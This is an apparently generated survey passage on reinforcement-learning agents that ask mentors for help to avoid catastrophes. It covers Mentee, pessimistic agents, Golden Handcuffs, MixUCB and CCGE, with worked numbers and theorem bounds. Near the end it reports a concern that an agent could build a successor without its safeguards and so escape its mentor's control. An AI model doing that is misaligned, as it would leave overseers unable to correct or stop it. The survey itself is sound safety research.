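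A test of Mentee used a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. Beating a mentor that moves at random is not hard, but the other agents kept exploring until they fell into traps.

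Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor. But when it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it can still fall into a trap if its model generalizes badly.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent cautious in the rest of its behaviour as well. Their agent keeps a large collection of world-models and weights each by how well it has predicted the past. It takes the models in order of weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

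Suppose a drone can fly the long way home or take a shortcut, and three models remain. The numbers are invented, and values lie between 0 and 1:

| World-model | Weight | Value of long route | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only A and B, whose weights add up to 0.97. The shortcut is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the drone takes it. With β = 0.98, the agent must also consider C, where the shortcut is worth nothing, so the drone flies the long way.

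Such an agent would explore very little, so it also needs a mentor. To decide whether to call the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It calls the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the mentor's estimated value is 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of a call is 0.3/2 = 15%. The agent also calls the mentor whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

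Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the chance that it asks the mentor for help approaches zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of crash. With high probability, the agent will not cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it.

The proof starts from the true world μ and defines a second world, μ_E, that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards. Data from before E cannot be used to distinguish them, so the weight of μ_E stays at a fixed fraction c of the weight of μ. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is always among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or calls the mentor. Models that cannot be ruled out before an unprecedented event therefore restrain this agent,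 although they left room for bad behaviour in the argument about an ordinary imitator.

The chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the initial weight of the true world. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight, and describing E takes 20 bits, so that c is about one in a million. If w is 0.5 and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, β must be within about five billionths of 1. The agent must then take seriously almost every world it can conceive of. For the initial weight to be as high as 0.5, the agent would first have to spend a long period only watching while the mentor makes every decision.

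This theorem applies even if nobody can define or recognize a catastrophe, which is its main advantage over a cost budget. But the agent can be run only with very simple sets of models, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent takes to approach it.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an agent that simply maximizes expected reward. They widen the range of rewards the agent thinks possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs also allow a huge loss, −L, that it will never receive.

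After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent expects them to continue in familiar situations, but it can't rule out that an unfamiliar one will start a permanent loss. Suppose this loss, L, is 999 and a drone's usual route has a value of 0.7. A new shortcut would have a value of 0.9 if all goes well, but the agent assigns a 0.1% chance to permanent loss. The shortcut's value is therefore 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 999, or about −0.1, so the drone keeps to the usual route. An agent that already earns close to the maximum can gain little from trying something new and could lose far more.

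At each step, the program chooses who acts:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a stretch of control, called a *rollout*, the mentor continues.
2. Otherwise, the program looks at the value of the agent's best option. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor acts for one step.
3. With probability t^(−1/3) at step t, the program also starts a rollout whatever the value is. It picks a mentor at random and gives it control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount.
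4. If neither condition calls a mentor, the agent takes its best option.

If the chance of permanent loss is p, the value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This falls to −1 or below once p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% for L = 999 and two in a million for L = 999,999. Raising L therefore makes the agent ask for help at smaller chances of permanent loss.

The agent stays safe through the calls in step 2 and learns from the rollouts in step 3. A mentor may know a strategy that yields reward only after many steps, so a rollout has to last long enough for the agent to see the results. The rollouts become longer but less frequent.

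### How much the mentor has to do

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which mentors act tends to zero, but under their schedule it falls slowly. At step one million with a discount of 0.99, a mentor rollout lasts about 230 steps and starts with a probability of 0.01. The agent acts for an average of 99 steps between rollouts, so the mentor's share is 230/(230 + 99), or about 70%. The table gives the same calculation for other steps and excludes calls triggered by the value threshold. The last column assumes 60 actions per second, the rate of the remote-controlled car in the SOOPER experiments.

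| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Steps in a rollout | Mentor's share of actions | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10% | 115 | 93% | 17 seconds |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% | 4.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% | 193 days |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% | 528 years |

A discount of 0.9 would reduce the share at one million steps to 19%, but the agent would then give almost no weight to anything more than 50 steps ahead. Calls triggered by the threshold add to this share. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of these calls is at most L/(1 − γ) times ln(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the true world. For L = 999, a discount of 0.99 and a world that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 6.9 million steps over the agent's life. The real number may be much smaller.

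The agent learns to match its best mentor. For any small ε, the paper measures *regret* as the expected number of the first T steps on which the agent's prospects are at least ε worse than that mentor's. This number grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). If the bound were exactly T^(2/3), the agent would be expected to fall this far short on at most 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion.

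The constants are much less encouraging. The theorem's bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed T, and the bound is informative only when it is below T. With L = 999, this term alone exceeds T until about 2 × 10^20 steps. Matching the mentor at one million steps would also mean little, because the mentor chooses most of the actions.

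The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, whereas regret in the earlier sections measured the reward lost compared with following a better policy from the beginning. If the agent has already wrecked the drone, a mentor who took over would earn nothing either, so the agent has no regret from then on. The capability theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent stays out of traps, and the safety theorem has to show this separately.

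### Simple events that have never happened

The safety theorem covers events that a short program can detect. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that checks whether E has just happened. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. The proof resembles the one for the pessimistic agent:

1. A program only slightly longer than K(E) can watch the history and stop at the first moment when E happens.
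2. The agent's initial beliefs include a world that behaves like the real one until that program stops, and pays −L from then on. Nothing that happens before E counts against this world.
3. When E happens, the chance of permanent loss is therefore at least about 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. With a large enough L, this lowers the value to −1 or below.
4. The agent acts only when its best option has a value above −1, and it takes that option. It therefore never chooses an action that would make E happen.

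L would have to be about a million if K(E) + C were 20 bits, and about 10^30 if it were 100 bits. The constant C depends on the computer that defines the program lengths, and the paper doesn't give its value, so a designer can't look up which catastrophes a given L prevents.

A larger L also helps prevent repeated mistakes. If L is a thousand times the minimum for some event, the agent can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences, so one careless mistake by a mentor wouldn't immediately allow the agent to repeat it.

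The theorem doesn't distinguish dangerous events from harmless ones. For example, reaching a round-numbered step is an event with a very short description, so for a large enough L the agent has to hand over control at such moments even if nothing else is unusual. Compared with the 2020 agent, Golden Handcuffs has a simpler design, a known rate of learning and a safety condition that doesn't depend on how complicated the true world is, but it is still impossible to compute. Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested whether neural networks can approximate it, but they hope so because some researchers think such networks already favour simple explanations in a similar way.

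### Mentors whose behaviour is learnable

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score each round by the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in it. They multiply these chances instead of adding them because the learner has to survive every round. To survive 10,000 rounds with 99% probability, a learner must keep its average risk to about one in a million per round.

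"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, any algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard setting, where there are no catastrophes, there is an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach zero.

The difficulty then depends on how predictable the mentor is. A mentor who follows a simple rule, such as never flying in wind above a certain speed, becomes predictable after a modest number of examples. If the mentor's judgement is good but follows no pattern the learner can pick up, the learner has to ask again in every new case. Golden Handcuffs allows requests to become rare without assuming that the mentor is predictable, but it protects only against catastrophes that have a short description.

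### Asking when the estimate is too uncertain

Practical methods replace the set of all possible worlds with something a computer can handle. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) considers a bandit problem in which the learner sees some information about each round before picking an action. The learner finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound and takes it if the gap between that action's upper and lower bounds is below a threshold Δ. Otherwise, it asks a human expert, who acts instead.

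If the learner's confidence bounds are correct, this rule keeps its loss below Δ whenever it acts alone. The best available action is worth at most the chosen action's upper bound, and the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, so the loss is at most the gap between them.

When the expert acts, the learner treats the choice as evidence that the other actions are probably worse. Su and colleagues stress that this step is essential, because a learner that ignored the expert's choices might never become more certain and so keep asking forever. Seeing the reward of the expert's action matters much less, and the theorem holds without it.

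The number of requests grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds and in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving Δ can quadruple it. The constants are large, as in other bounds of this kind. In an experiment where a robot picks up food with a fork, the formula's upper limit is at least 1,200 requests for a run of about 300 rounds, so it doesn't guarantee any reduction.

In experiments, the learners stopped asking the expert for help early on. On artificial data, a learner that saw only the expert's choices stopped asking after about 100 rounds. Learners that also saw the reward of the expert's action, or the expected rewards of every action, stopped within 30. On the food-handling data and two medical datasets, learners with an expert did better than one that worked alone.

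The medical results make the method look better than it is because the simulated expert always gave the correct answer. On the artificial data, the expert often chose badly, and the two kinds of learner that relied on its choices earned less total reward than the learner that worked alone. Under Su and colleagues' formula, when an expert chooses among three actions and the best reward is 1, the average loss per request is up to 0.42 if the expert only mildly prefers better actions, and 0.013 if its preference is five times as strong. Asking such an expert is worthwhile only if the mistakes this prevents would lose more reward than the expert's own choices do.

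"Safe" also has a narrow meaning here. The thresholds for the medical data were 0.625 on a scale where a correct diagnosis earns 1, so the guarantee would permit an action that is right 30% of the time when another is right 90% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of the features, an assumption that fit all three real datasets poorly. A bandit has no states to get trapped in, so the method treats a fatal action as merely a low reward.

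### Following the expert's suggestions

Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Some Supervision Required*, use uncertainty to combine an expert with deep reinforcement learning in tasks with many steps. Their method, CCGE, estimates the value Q of an action and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty can come from the disagreement between two networks or from a prediction of the network's own error. CCGE adds the uncertainty to the value, for both the learner's action and the expert's, and follows the expert if

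(upper value of expert's action − upper value of learner's action) / Q(learner's action) ≥ λ

The threshold λ is usually 1, or about 0.1 for tasks that are hard to explore. Suppose the learner's action has a value of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and the expert's action has a value of 9 with an uncertainty of 4. The upper values are 11 and 13, so the ratio is 0.2, and a learner with λ = 0.1 follows the expert. If experience then lowers the expert's uncertainty to 1, its upper value falls to 10 and the learner takes its own action.

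The rule is optimistic. If the learner's own action had an uncertainty of 8 instead of 1, its upper value would be 18, and the learner would take this untested action over the expert's. Under MixUCB, the learner would query the expert in that situation. CCGE is therefore a way to learn faster from an expert, but protecting against irreversible mistakes would require a different rule.

CCGE can speed up learning. On a simulated four-legged robot, a standard algorithm first learned to stand still, then needed about 300,000 more steps to learn to walk. CCGE with an expert that could mostly walk needed only about 15% as many steps in total. An expert that had only learned to stand slowed the learner slightly, though the learner eventually surpassed it. On another robot, the choice of expert determined whether CCGE did better or worse than learning alone, and mattered far more than how uncertainty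 was measured.

Given a hand-written controller that could partly fly a quadcopter through a series of waypoints, CCGE quickly outperformed it. A more conservative competing method did better than CCGE on tasks with a narrow range of good action sequences, such as hammering and flying a fixed-wing aircraft.

CCGE also needs the expert's suggestion at every training step, because it compares that suggestion with the learner's own action before choosing between them. A program can easily provide these suggestions, but a human expert would have to supply them continuously, even though the learner ignored most of them. MixUCB decides whether to query the expert without first needing a suggestion.

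### Mentors who err or arrive late

Acting in the agent's place is easier for a mentor than supervising the agent. An overseer who blocks dangerous actions has to recognize the danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. With Golden Handcuffs, the mentor only needs to know a safe action.

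A mentor may find it hard to know a safe action in the state the agent leaves behind. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors to avoid bad events when each takes over after other policies have acted.

A mentor's mistakes matter most at the beginning, when the mentor acts most often. On the Golden Handcuffs schedule with a discount of 0.99, mentors take roughly three quarters of the first million actions. If they make a fatal mistake once in a million actions, the chance of a disaster in that period, calculated from the schedule, is about 53%. That is not much lower than the 63% for a mentor who takes every action.

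All the proofs assume that the mentor acts in the same step as the request. If the agent takes 60 actions per second, a mentor who takes one second to respond is 60 steps late, and none of these theorems covers what the agent does while it waits.

Ebtekar and Cohen raise another problem, which even a prompt and competent mentor might not solve. The agent could create a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might have no power over the successor.

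### Doing better than the mentor

A learner under these rules can do better than its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, so it averages 0.75. The pessimistic agent learns that heads earns more reward and provably chooses it more than half the time. Both actions are familiar, so the agent does nothing unprecedented by choosing the better one more often. Mentee improved on its mentor in the same way, by returning to squares where it had already found rewards instead of wandering off.

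But if a better result requires something new that a short program can describe, the agent must not do it. Stepping onto the staircase in the cliff example is easy to describe, so a sufficiently cautious agent would never be the first to do it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this rule would also block superhuman achievements that the mentors can't reach. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can formally verify that these mentors are safe.
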